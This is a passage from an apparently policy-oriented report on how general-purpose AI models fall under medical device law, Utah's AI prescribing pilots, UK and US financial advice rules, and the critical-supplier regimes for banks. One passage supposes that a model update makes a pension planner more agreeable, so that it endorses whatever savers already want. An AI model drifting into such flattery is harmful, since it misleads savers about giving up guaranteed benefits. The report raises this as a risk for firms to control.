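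No separate integrator is involved here. The developer runs the app, writes the marketing and chooses which records the model can read, so if the product is a device, the developer is its manufacturer. It would then need evidence of safety, a quality system and a procedure for reporting incidents. OpenAI's description of the product directly addresses the legal definition. Much depends on how the feature responds when the patient connects her kidney results and asks about her painkiller. A general explanation of why kidney function affects dosing resembles health education, while telling her how many tablets to take is much harder to distinguish from treatment advice.

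Developers can also release a medical model without selling a medical product. In 2025, Google released MedGemma, a family of open-weights models trained on medical text and images. Google stated in the documentation that the models' outputs were not intended to directly inform diagnosis or treatment, and left it to others to adapt and validate the models for clinical use. Medical training is strong evidence that a model is for use in medicine, but it does not necessarily make the developer the manufacturer of every device built on the model, just as a laboratory supplier is not the manufacturer of every test that contains its materials.

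### The model as a component

When a health-software firm pays for access to a general-purpose model and builds a dosing assistant on it, the firm is the device's manufacturer and the model's developer is a supplier, like a company that makes a pump's battery. The firm must show that the finished product is safe, and the regulator learns about the model mostly from the firm's files.

American law could in theory reach further because its definition of a device includes components, but the FDA does not require makers of components for other companies' devices to register, and its quality rules for manufacturers do not bind them. Under its long-standing guidance on off-the-shelf software, the device's manufacturer is responsible for the software's continued safe performance, even though the manufacturer has no control over how its supplier develops it. EU inspectors may visit a manufacturer's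 suppliers, but that power was designed for factories that make physical parts. Inspectors would learn little about a model just from visiting the developer's premises, and the developer may be on another continent.

A hospital that builds a dosing tool from a model's downloaded weights can be the tool's maker. If the tool is for the hospital's own patients, EU law exempts it from the usual certification, as long as the hospital meets safety requirements, documents the tool and can justify not buying an equivalent product. The model's developer has no role in this process and may not know that the tool exists.

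The firm often cannot answer the regulator's questions about its supplier's model. It may not know what data the developer trained the model on, how often the model errs on kidney patients, or which safeguards the developer applies before returning an answer. MedTech Dive reports that neither device makers nor the FDA may know how a third-party model works. Testing the finished product only partly compensates. The FDA conceded in an August 2026 discussion paper, quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, that its usual method of testing a representative sample may not work for generative AI because the range of possible questions and answers is too large.

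The FDA's proposed solution is a "foundation model device master file". Suppliers of other components already use master files to give the FDA confidential information that it can consult when reviewing a customer's device. A model developer could use one to describe its training and testing without revealing them to the device maker. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that developers could participate more directly in device regulation without becoming the sponsor, the company that applies to market the device. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the sponsor would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

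Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that master files would be voluntary. A developer that earns little from medical customers has few reasons to prepare one, and a developer whose terms forbid clinical use has even fewer. Device makers could press for a file by choosing suppliers that have one, but this would work only if several good models were available. The files would give the regulator better information about a model but no power to order the developer to change it.

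### When the supplier changes the model

The developer of a model behind an API can update it, change its safety filters or retire it while the dosing assistant is in use, whereas a battery stays the same after the factory installs it in a pump. Suppose the firm tests its product on the records of 2,000 kidney patients, and the developer then releases a version that is better at mathematics but handles one painkiller differently. The firm would then have evidence only for the old version, and patients would get answers from a new one that nobody has tested on people like them.

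Device law requires the manufacturer to control such changes. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness can require a new submission. A manufacturer can avoid repeated submissions through a predetermined change control plan, in which the FDA approves in advance certain future modifications and the method for testing them. *Evidence Synthesis* notes that the EU and UK regimes also expect structured and validated updates. But a change control plan works best for changes that the manufacturer makes itself, since a firm cannot describe in advance what its supplier will do.

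Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists updates by a third-party model developer among the changes that concern the FDA, alongside retraining by the sponsor and continuing evolution of the model. The device firm can protect itself by contract. It can pay for access to a fixed version, require notice before the developer withdraws it, and repeat its tests before switching. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* says version changes "cannot be silent" and recommends that hospitals manage model versions much as they manage their lists of approved drugs, with new tests and a traceable approval for each change.

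A small firm may lack the bargaining power to obtain these terms. Downloaded weights solve this problem, because a copy on the firm's servers stays the same until the firm replaces it. But the firm then has to find and fix faults without the developer's help.

If a model update makes the dosing assistant unsafe, the regulator can order the firm to withdraw the assistant. It cannot issue a comparable order to the developer, whose updated model continues to run in every other customer's product. Whether the developer should pay for the patient's injury is a separate question of product liability.

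### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

The master-file proposal is part of the FDA's first broad attempt to work out how generative AI fits into device law. The FDA published the paper containing the proposal on 18 August 2026 and accepted comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026). According to the agency's page on it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

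Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper classifies risk on two scales. One runs from software that only informs, through software that directs an action or takes one under supervision, to software that acts alone. The other measures the consequences of a wrong answer. The FDA is also considering an approach modelled on the training and licensing of doctors. A product would first undergo standard tests of its clinical knowledge and safety, and the maker would then confirm its performance in real or realistic clinical use.

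The FDA might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz is sceptical because the FDA has offered this exchange before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to follow through. She thinks the proposed premarket measures fit within existing processes but the monitoring ideas may need new authority. These measures would apply to the final product that reaches the user, judged by its intended use. A chatbot whose developer has successfully disclaimed medical use would therefore fall outside the system, even if it did badly on the tests.

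*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments. According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), groups representing doctors and hospitals want the agency to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the makers of the tools are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is persuasive for holding a company responsible rather than a doctor, but it is less helpful for choosing between the two companies behind a dosing assistant, since the integrator knows the product and the developer knows the model.

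Some lawyers also question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The FDA regulates products, while US states license the people who practise medicine.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has used its powers under that division to let AI systems issue prescriptions. A state office for AI policy, created in 2024, can agree with the relevant licensing authority to suspend particular state rules for one company for up to a year, with extensions. The office's first prescribing agreement was with Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and employs doctors for video consultations. Doctronic supported its application with its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its system and a clinician agreed on the leading diagnosis in 81 per cent of cases.

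Under the agreement, Doctronic's system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot start a treatment or change a dose. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 191 medicines are permitted. The list includes ibuprofen, naproxen and other painkillers that can harm people with weak kidneys. The system must ask about other illnesses, medicines and side effects, and pass complicated cases to a doctor.

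Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) places all its conditions on Doctronic. The company must file monthly reports, tell patients that they are dealing with AI, protect their data and report any harm it learns of. It also accepts full responsibility for monitoring and maintaining the system, and agrees to cover claims against the state authorities. If another company supplies the underlying model, that company is not a party to the agreement and owes the state nothing under it. No term deals specifically with updates to such a model.

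Doctors review the system's decisions in three stages. At first a doctor checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, then every renewal afterwards, and finally a monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent. The original agreement moved the whole system to the second stage after 250 patients. The state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines, and it has removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide.

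In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot and recommended suspending it immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce argued in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so patients were receiving the normal standard of care. That answer was reasonable for the first stage but did not address later stages, in which a patient could receive her tablets before any doctor saw the renewal decision. The board now has a working group that comments on new proposals.

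In October 2026, Utah added three pilots, covering acne prescriptions, refills and exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, is the first to let an AI system start a treatment. It costs patients from $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The system can prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and must exclude or refer children, pregnant women and people with organ impairment. In the first stage, two doctors must approve each prescription. Nolla can apply to move to the next stage only after the system and the doctors have agreed in at least 95 per cent of cases and the system has missed none of its mandatory exclusions.

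The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that every prescription is issued under a licensed doctor's name and that companies must insure against AI errors. Responsibility therefore rests with the integrator and the doctor, whom the state can discipline or remove from the programme. The state's waivers do not affect the FDA's jurisdiction, so a company whose software is a device still needs whatever federal authorisation the law requires. A model developer that sold one of these companies access to its model would not have to deal with the state or the FDA.

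## Financial services: when a chatbot gives regulated advice

British financial law depends on what a company does, whereas medical device law depends on what a manufacturer claims for its product. A developer therefore cannot escape financial law simply by declaring that its chatbot is not a financial adviser. A person who advised savers for a living to move their pensions out of their employers' schemes would need permission. But the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how UK financial firms treat their customers, regards general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit.

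### The perimeter

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 forbids anyone to carry on a "regulated activity" in the UK without authorisation or an exemption. The Treasury sets the list of these activities, which includes taking deposits, managing investments, arranging deals and giving investment advice. The boundary between these activities and everything else is called the perimeter. A company is inside it only if its activity concerns a listed product and it acts "by way of business", meaning continuously and for commercial purposes (Mills 2026, *AI and the future of retail financial services*). Sheldon Mills, who led a review of AI for the FCA's board, notes that the FCA can regulate a listed activity whether the company is a bank, a technology firm "or even a dentist".

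Carrying on a regulated activity without permission is a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. The FCA can also ask a court to stop the business and make it compensate customers. An authorised firm must follow the FCA's rulebook, and its customers can take complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service. If the firm fails, a compensation scheme may cover their losses. Customers of a company outside the perimeter can use neither the ombudsman nor the compensation scheme.

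### The saver's question under the UK tests

The saver's scheme guarantees him an income, so his question falls under an activity that the Treasury added to the list in 2015: advising people on the merits of giving up guaranteed pension benefits. An answer that only explains how transfers work is information, but one that considers his age and debts and then tells him to transfer is about the merits and looks like advice.

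Advice on ordinary investments is regulated only if it concerns a particular product. "Shares usually beat cash over twenty years" is too general, but a recommendation to buy a named fund is specific enough. Since 2018, most authorised firms give regulated investment advice only when they make a personal recommendation, meaning one based on the customer's circumstances or presented as suitable for them. This exception does not cover unauthorised companies, so the wider definition still applies to an unauthorised developer.

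The developer's best defence is the business test, which for most investment activities requires a company to be in the business of carrying on that activity. Giving some advice in the course of another business is not enough. A general-purpose assistant's other uses, such as writing poems and correcting spreadsheets, support this defence, but the developer may also answer financial questions from a vast number of people every day, some of them paying customers. No court is known to have applied the test to a general-purpose chatbot. A developer without a UK place of business may also be able to use an exclusion for overseas companies, which covers much investment advice that customers seek on their own initiative.

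Arranging, which means helping to bring about a transaction, is a separate activity. A chatbot that only tells the saver to transfer his pension is not arranging, but software that completes and submits the forms may be. The law excludes companies that merely provide a means of communication, such as a telephone network.

The rules on financial promotion are wider. Only an authorised person may invite or induce people to invest in the course of business, unless an authorised firm has approved the content. This restriction also covers messages from abroad that can have an effect in the UK. It applies only where there is some element of persuasion, so a neutral answer to the saver's question would probably fall outside it.

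| Activity | What it covers | A chatbot that only answers the saver | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | Views on the merits of a pension transfer or a particular investment | Arguable, mainly because of the business test | Building or selling the product for financial advice |
| Arranging | Helping to bring about a transaction | No | Completing and submitting the transfer forms |
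| Managing | Deciding how to invest someone else's money | No | Authority to move his savings between funds |
| Financial promotion | Persuading people to invest, in the course of business | Usually no | Payment from a fund company for a recommendation |

The saver has one protection regardless of who advised him. If his guaranteed benefits are worth more than £30,000, the scheme's trustees must check that he has taken advice from an authorised adviser before they transfer the money. He does not have to follow that advice. People with smaller pensions, and people who ask a chatbot about loans or shares, do not have this protection.

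### The FCA's position

The FCA says that general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit and that tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The solicitor Gareth Fatchett disputes the FCA's conclusion on general-purpose chatbots in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), arguing that it deserves serious scrutiny, though there are legal complications.

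Fatchett has a point, because the list of regulated activities has no exception for general-purpose products, and the FCA's distinction brings back something close to the intended purpose test from medical device law. The business test gives the distinction some legal support, but that support weakens as people ask chatbots for more financial advice. A court would not have to follow the FCA's view. Under the 2000 Act, a customer can sometimes cancel an agreement with an unauthorised company and claim compensation, so a subscriber who lost money might be able to test the distinction in court without the regulator.

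If the FCA is right, a saver's protection depends on how he reaches the model. If he uses the developer's own app, no financial regulator protects him. If he uses a retirement planner that his pension provider bought from a software firm, the provider is responsible for the advice as an authorised firm, and the software firm may need its own permission if it advises savers directly. The developer of the planner's model needs no permission, and neither does the developer of a model that a bank downloads and runs on its own servers.

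Many consumers do not know that they have no formal route to redress after using a general-purpose tool for advice about investment options. Only 40 per cent correctly identified this in an April 2026 survey of 5,026 consumers, EconoTimes reports. In July the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them, and 44 per cent of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated.

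The FCA has responded by asking developers for help. In October 2026 Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, called for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers", as Grice (2026) reports in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*. The FCA set no deadline, and it would have little power to enforce one against companies it considers outside its remit. The saver would learn from a disclaimer that he cannot go to the ombudsman, but the advice would not improve, as with the Italian warnings about hallucinations.

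### Investment advisers in the United States

American federal law also defines an investment adviser by activity. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an adviser is anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. Advisers generally must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state, and they owe their clients a fiduciary duty, meaning they must put the client's interests first. Advice to move retirement savings into particular funds would concern securities. A developer could argue, as in the UK, that advising is not its business, and that users of a free chatbot pay it nothing.

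The Investment Advisers Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications "of general and regular circulation". In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied the exclusion to Christopher Lowe, who had kept selling investment newsletters after the SEC revoked his firm's registration. The newsletters were impersonal, because Lowe sent every subscriber the same text without adapting it to anyone's finances. A chatbot that explains pension transfers in general terms resembles a newsletter, but one that asks about a saver's age, debts and other savings before recommending a fund is giving the kind of personal advice the court distinguished from publishing. The SEC is not known to have brought a case over such advice against the developer of a general-purpose model.

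### The Mills Review

Mills's review, which the FCA published on 6 July 2026, drew on 140 written submissions and the April survey. About 26 per cent of survey respondents trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, though this is not evidence that anyone has lost money. Only about 9 per cent of British consumers use traditional regulated advice, so chatbots are reaching people whom the regulated industry has not served. Mills treats this as both an opportunity and a danger.

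Mills concludes that the regulatory framework is sound overall and that regulating by activity remains broadly right. He tests the framework against five stages of increasing autonomy, in which the AI serves as a tool, works alongside a person, recommends options, prepares actions for approval and finally acts alone within agreed limits. The rules on senior managers, which bind banks, work well through the first three stages. But the perimeter, which determines whether a developer has any duties under financial regulation, comes under pressure at the third stage, when a system makes personalised recommendations. Chatbots have already reached that stage.

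He also describes a competitive problem. Under rules on "targeted support", authorised firms can suggest a course of action designed for a group of customers with similar characteristics, without giving full individual advice. The saver's pension provider could use these rules to tell him what might suit people of his age with similar savings, whereas an unauthorised chatbot can take account of everything he tells it. Regulated firms have a commercial interest in complaining that they face restrictions chatbots do not, but the complaint is accurate.

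Mills recommends that the FCA review the scale and effects of general-purpose models outside the perimeter. Lawyers would examine how the tests for advice, arranging, promotion and business apply to long conversations with a chatbot. The FCA would then choose between amending its guidance, asking the government to move the perimeter and leaving things as they are. Mills wants the work finished within three to six months, by 6 January 2027 at the latest.

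The FCA is not known to have begun that review. In October it was building six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work, according to EconoTimes, which does not say whether the perimeter review is the one left out. The Treasury's Financial Services AI Adoption Plan, also from July, recommends a review of advice-like answers from general-purpose models, according to the software vendor Aveni. The FCA has maintained that it does not plan extra regulations for AI.

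For the longer term, Mills proposes giving the FCA new direct powers under the Designated Activities Regime. Under that regime, the Treasury can designate an activity and the FCA can make rules for anyone who carries it on, without requiring full authorisation. Mills also wants the FCA and other sector regulators to be able to use the CMA's platform powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act directly, and he wants to widen the rules on critical third parties, which currently cover only systemic risks.

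Designation would suit chatbots better than authorisation. Full authorisation would subject a developer to a rulebook written for firms that advise on or sell financial products, and the developer might respond by blocking all questions about money. A rule for a designated activity could be much narrower. It might require any company whose chatbot discusses pension transfers to warn users about losing guaranteed benefits and refer them to an authorised adviser. But the Treasury would first have to define an activity that covers the saver's conversation without also covering search engines and newspapers. The existing perimeter is hard to apply for the same reason.

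### What a bank must answer for

The FCA can hold an authorised firm responsible for the results of a model it uses. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, by Kirk, Toms and colleagues, advises firms that they remain responsible for outcomes no matter who built the model. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the same applies when a firm uses AI agents.

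Three sets of rules produce this result. The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals responsible for parts of a firm, and the FCA can penalise them personally if a breach occurs in their area and they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes giving them information they can understand. Model risk management is the set of controls a bank uses to test its models, approve them for particular uses and monitor them afterwards.

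In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) set the pattern for model risk management in the US by telling banks that independent, competent people should challenge every important model. If a model came from an outside supplier, the bank was to obtain evidence of how the supplier had developed and tested it, check that it worked for the bank's own purposes and plan for losing access to it. The OCC began to relax its approach in October 2025, when it told smaller banks that they did not have to validate models every year. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, has since 2024 expected larger banks to satisfy themselves that suppliers' models meet the same standards as models they build themselves.

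These expectations were easier to meet with a credit-scoring model. The supplier could list the twenty or so factors that determined a score, and the bank could compare the scores with its own repayment records. Like a device maker, a bank that buys a general-purpose model knows little about its training and cannot test every possible question. It also cannot trace why the model gave a particular answer. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 46 per cent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because much of it came from other companies.

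A supplier's update can also invalidate a financial firm's testing, just as it can a device maker's. The pension provider's planner might correctly warn members against giving up guaranteed benefits, then start endorsing whatever they already want to do after an update makes the model more agreeable. Mills observes that traditional validation at a single point in time does not always handle such changes well, and that firms stay accountable even for model behaviour they do not directly control.

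The provider can still control how it uses the model. Like a device maker, it can fix the version and repeat its tests. It can also block certain topics and send every transfer recommendation to a human adviser. These measures may amount to reasonable steps, but Kirk and colleagues warn that a firm cannot just assert that a person remains in the loop. It should document that person's duties and when they can intervene. An adviser who approves 300 recommendations a day without time to read the files provides little control.

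Mills reports that none of the firms argued for changing the senior managers model, although many wanted to know what "reasonable steps" means when a supplier's model does the work. TheCityUK, an industry body, asked for clarity on cases involving unregulated technology providers. The examples of good and poor practice in the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) introduced no new requirements. When the FCA published them, it also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026).

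The case for making the bank responsible is strong where the bank can choose between suppliers and check the results. But the FCA, like a medical device regulator, can order firms to stop using a faulty model but cannot order the developer to correct it, even if a hundred firms find the same fault. Mills wants the FCA to expand its AI Lab so that it can assess models itself. Kirk and colleagues explain that this would make the FCA less dependent on developers' own assessments.

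### Paid placement and AI agents

Developers may come within the regulatory perimeter as their businesses change. Mills had not seen technology firms trying to make financial services a core business, but he expects subscription tiers, referral fees and paid placement to make that perimeter less clear.

If a fund company pays a developer each time the developer's chatbot recommends the company's pension, the payment affects several of the legal tests. The recommendation becomes much easier to describe as an inducement to invest. Introducing customers for a fee may count as arranging, and regular income from recommendations makes it harder to argue that the developer is not in the business of advising. The developer could ask an authorised firm to approve its promotions, but that firm would struggle to approve text that the model generates afresh for each user. A flat subscription would have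 a much smaller effect, since the price does not depend on what the user asks about.

Agents that act for users trigger financial regulation more directly. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November 2026, sets out expectations for regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms that plan to offer such agents. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA is mainly concerned with agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Some products may need authorisation at launch, while others may come within scope as they develop. Stan's *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (2026) reports that a company cannot avoid the need for authorisation by calling itself a provider.

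The law already has categories for many of these actions. An agent with discretion to move the saver's money between funds may be managing investments, and one that finds him a loan may be acting as a credit broker. Starting a payment from his bank account can be a payment service, which needs permission under separate regulations. A developer whose own app does these things for paying customers would find it very hard to claim that it only supplies information. A developer could also cross the perimeter with an update that connects users' bank accounts to a chatbot that previously only answered questions.

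When an integrator builds the agent on paid access to a model, the integrator normally needs the permission, because it has the customer's authority to act and carries out the transaction. The developer's position is less certain if its own software stores the customer's login details or places the order, whatever the contract calls the developer. Rusu has said the FCA will work with leading AI developers, industry and other regulators on a framework for agents' identity, authority and accountability. EconoTimes reports that she also wants major incident reports to cover significant AI failures and near misses.

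This approach cannot cover models that people download and run themselves. If the saver installs an open model on his own computer, connects it to his investment account and lets it trade, he is managing his own money and needs no permission. The developer that published the weights has not dealt with him or handled his money. His investment platform is authorised, so the FCA can require it to look for harmful patterns in the orders it receives, but the platform may not be able to tell that an agent placed them.

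## Direct oversight of critical suppliers to banks

Financial authorities have one power over suppliers that applies even to companies outside financial regulation. They can name a company whose failure would disrupt many financial firms at once, and then supervise it directly. Legislators mainly had cloud computing companies in mind. By early December 2026, neither the UK nor the EU was known to have named a company whose main business is training AI models, though the officials who run the EU's scheme expect such companies to qualify.

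### The risk of a shared supplier

A bank can examine its own suppliers, but it cannot see how many other banks depend on them. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, has monitored this problem since 2017, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). In 2021 the committee concluded that growing reliance on a few suppliers could endanger financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly. A cloud outage in October 2025 affected numerous financial firms at once, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

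General-purpose models may create the same dependence. Firms told Mills that they rely on a core group of American models and a handful of cloud companies. Suppose the saver's bank, pension provider and insurer all use one developer's model. If the developer's servers fail, or an attacker breaks into them, all three lose the service at the same time. If the developer releases a worse version, all three may get worse answers on the same day.

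Mills also warns that firms using similar models may make similar decisions. If a dozen lenders use the same model to assess the same kind of borrower, they may all refuse those borrowers in the same month, which in a recession would make credit scarcer just when people need it. Regulators may know little about how many firms use which model until something goes wrong.

The rules on critical suppliers mainly concern interruptions, so they suit an outage much better than a mistake that many firms make together. Similar decisions by lenders are harder to regulate because the model keeps working and every lender receives the service it paid for.

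### How the UK designates a supplier

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 allows the Treasury to designate a supplier as a critical third party. It can do so only if, in its opinion, a failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how material the services are to essential activities, and the number and type of firms the supplier serves. The test does not mention technology, so a company that supplies something else could also meet it.

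Designation normally begins when the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA recommend a supplier to the Treasury, though the Treasury can also act without a recommendation. If the Treasury sees merit in the case, it writes to the company, which usually has three months to respond. The Treasury generally aims to decide within three months after that, and must consult the regulators first. It designates a supplier by making regulations, which neither House of Parliament debates or approves.

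HM Treasury designates a legal entity rather than a service, but tells the company which services it considers material. The regulators review that list periodically and can recommend that the Treasury remove a designation when a supplier no longer poses a systemic risk.

The Treasury announced its first designations on 10 July 2026, four days after Mills published his review. They took effect on 13 July and cover Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* describes all four as cloud service providers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also train general-purpose models, but the Treasury designated their cloud subsidiaries, not the laboratories that build the models.

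The regulators published their rules for critical third parties in November 2024, but the rules bound no company until the Treasury designated one. A designated company must manage the risks to its services, including those from its own suppliers. It must also protect itself against cyberattacks, control changes to its systems and report incidents. Six broader rules, modelled on the FCA's principles for financial firms, require integrity, prudence and openness with regulators, among other things. The regulators can demand information from the company. Claims Journal (2024) reported that they can also make it commission a review that collects information from inside the company, as they already do with banks.

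A company that breaks the rules risks public censure, conditions on its services or a ban on supplying authorised firms. The ban would be hard to use against a large cloud company, because cutting Amazon off from British banks would cause the disruption that the regulators want to prevent. It would be a more credible threat against a developer if banks could easily replace its model, but such a developer would be a weak candidate for designation.

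Direct supervision also covers only the systemic services that the company supplies to the financial sector, and the regulators look at whether those services are resilient. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that designation is not the same as authorisation. Designation also does not change banks' own duties.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was not confident that the financial system was ready for a major AI incident, according to mallowstreet's *Treasury moves to regulate cloud providers*. The committee welcomed the July designations but said that the government might need to consider specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Lewis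 Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). The Treasury has so far acted only on the part of the recommendation about cloud providers.

From 18 March 2027 many financial firms must submit an annual register of their material suppliers, which may give the regulators better evidence. The FCA has indicated that it will use the registers to find candidates for designation as critical third parties. The law does not cap the number of critical third parties.

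### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for information and communications technology (ICT). The EU's three financial supervisory authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, used these registers to decide which suppliers were critical.

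DORA sets four main criteria for deciding whether a supplier is critical. The authorities consider how far a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, how important the firms that rely on it are, whether firms use it directly or through a subcontractor for critical or important functions, and how difficult it would be to replace. The European Commission set out more detailed measures in a separate regulation. Some respondents to its consultation thought the threshold was too low, but the Commission left the text largely unchanged, according to Linklaters' *Commission finalises approach to criticality criteria and oversight fees*.

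A supplier that the authorities provisionally consider critical has six weeks to send them a reasoned statement, which may argue against designation. On 18 November 2025 the authorities published a list of 19 designated companies (EIOPA, *European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). It includes the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services (FStech, *EU names 19 ‘critical’ tech providers under DORA*). It does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company that mainly develops models.

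One of the three authorities then becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand information, investigate, inspect premises and make recommendations, and the supplier pays an annual fee for this oversight. The recommendations are not binding. The supplier may refuse to follow them and explain why, and the authority can publicise the refusal. As a last resort, regulators can make financial firms suspend or end their use of the service, according to FinTech Global's *DORA CTPPs explained* (2026).

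DORA also allows penalty payments of up to 1 per cent of a supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of a breach, for at most six months. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, would risk up to €1 million a day and roughly €180 million in total. The overseer can use these payments to enforce its demands for information, inspections and progress reports, but not to penalise a supplier for rejecting its recommendations.

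A supplier based outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within 12 months of designation, or financial firms may have to stop using it. The subsidiary gives the overseer a company in the EU to deal with, but the supplier's systems and the people who run them may be elsewhere. Inspectors can visit premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the country's authorities do not object. WatersTechnology's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* reports that risk managers at financial firms doubt how far EU regulators can make foreign technology companies comply.

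The difficulty would be greater with a model developer. A cloud company has data centres in Europe that inspectors can visit. A developer may have a Dublin office that handles contracts and privacy complaints, while the researchers who know why the model behaves as it does work in San Francisco. If the developer refused to admit inspectors to its San Francisco office, the overseer would have to rely on documents, penalties and pressure from the developer's European customers.

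Those customers already put some pressure on developers that have not been designated. DORA requires financial firms to include certain terms in their technology contracts, including clear service levels, continuity arrangements and termination rights. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third party providers under DORA* advises undesignated suppliers to meet these standards too. In July 2026 the three authorities issued a statement on frontier AI (the most capable models), and Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) expects financial firms to ask developers to respond to its specific points. A developer can negotiate or refuse such requests, as it can with those from medical device makers, so their effect depends on how much it wants the business.

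The statement mostly concerned cyberattacks that use AI. In it, the authorities said they had "initiated targeted engagement" with some of the designated suppliers about how they handle the new risks, Pinsent Masons reports. The authorities will use the answers to plan later oversight, according to Linklaters' *EU supervisors suggest how financial firms should prevent detect and manage AI*. Supervisors can therefore already ask a cloud company about the dangers of advanced models, but they cannot yet question the developers under DORA.

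### AI developers and the Paris conference

On 2 December 2026, officials discussing DORA at a conference in Paris indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight for the three authorities, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework. The officials did not announce a designation or give a timetable. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) is the fullest public account. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reports only that DORA "could eventually reach" such companies.

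The Paris officials' remarks at the conference do not bind anyone, but their expectation deserves more weight than a law firm's forecast because they can see the registers that show which suppliers European firms use and for what. That expectation also fits the regime's timetable, because the authorities are likely to update the list annually.

DORA allows a supplier that is not on the list to ask for designation. Developers have a commercial reason to ask, because a cautious bank has to satisfy its own risk department before it buys a model, and the sale may be easier if European supervisors already oversee the developer. That oversight should give the bank only limited comfort. TLT warns that it does not replace a firm's own contractual protections, and checking a developer's plans for an outage does not establish whether its model gives good advice on pensions.

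### The Bank Service Company Act in the United States

In the United States, federal banking agencies can oversee certain services that suppliers perform for banks without first designating the supplier or showing that its failure would threaten the financial system. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation regulate and examine these services as if the bank were performing them on its own premises. The bank must tell its agency about the arrangement within 30 days.

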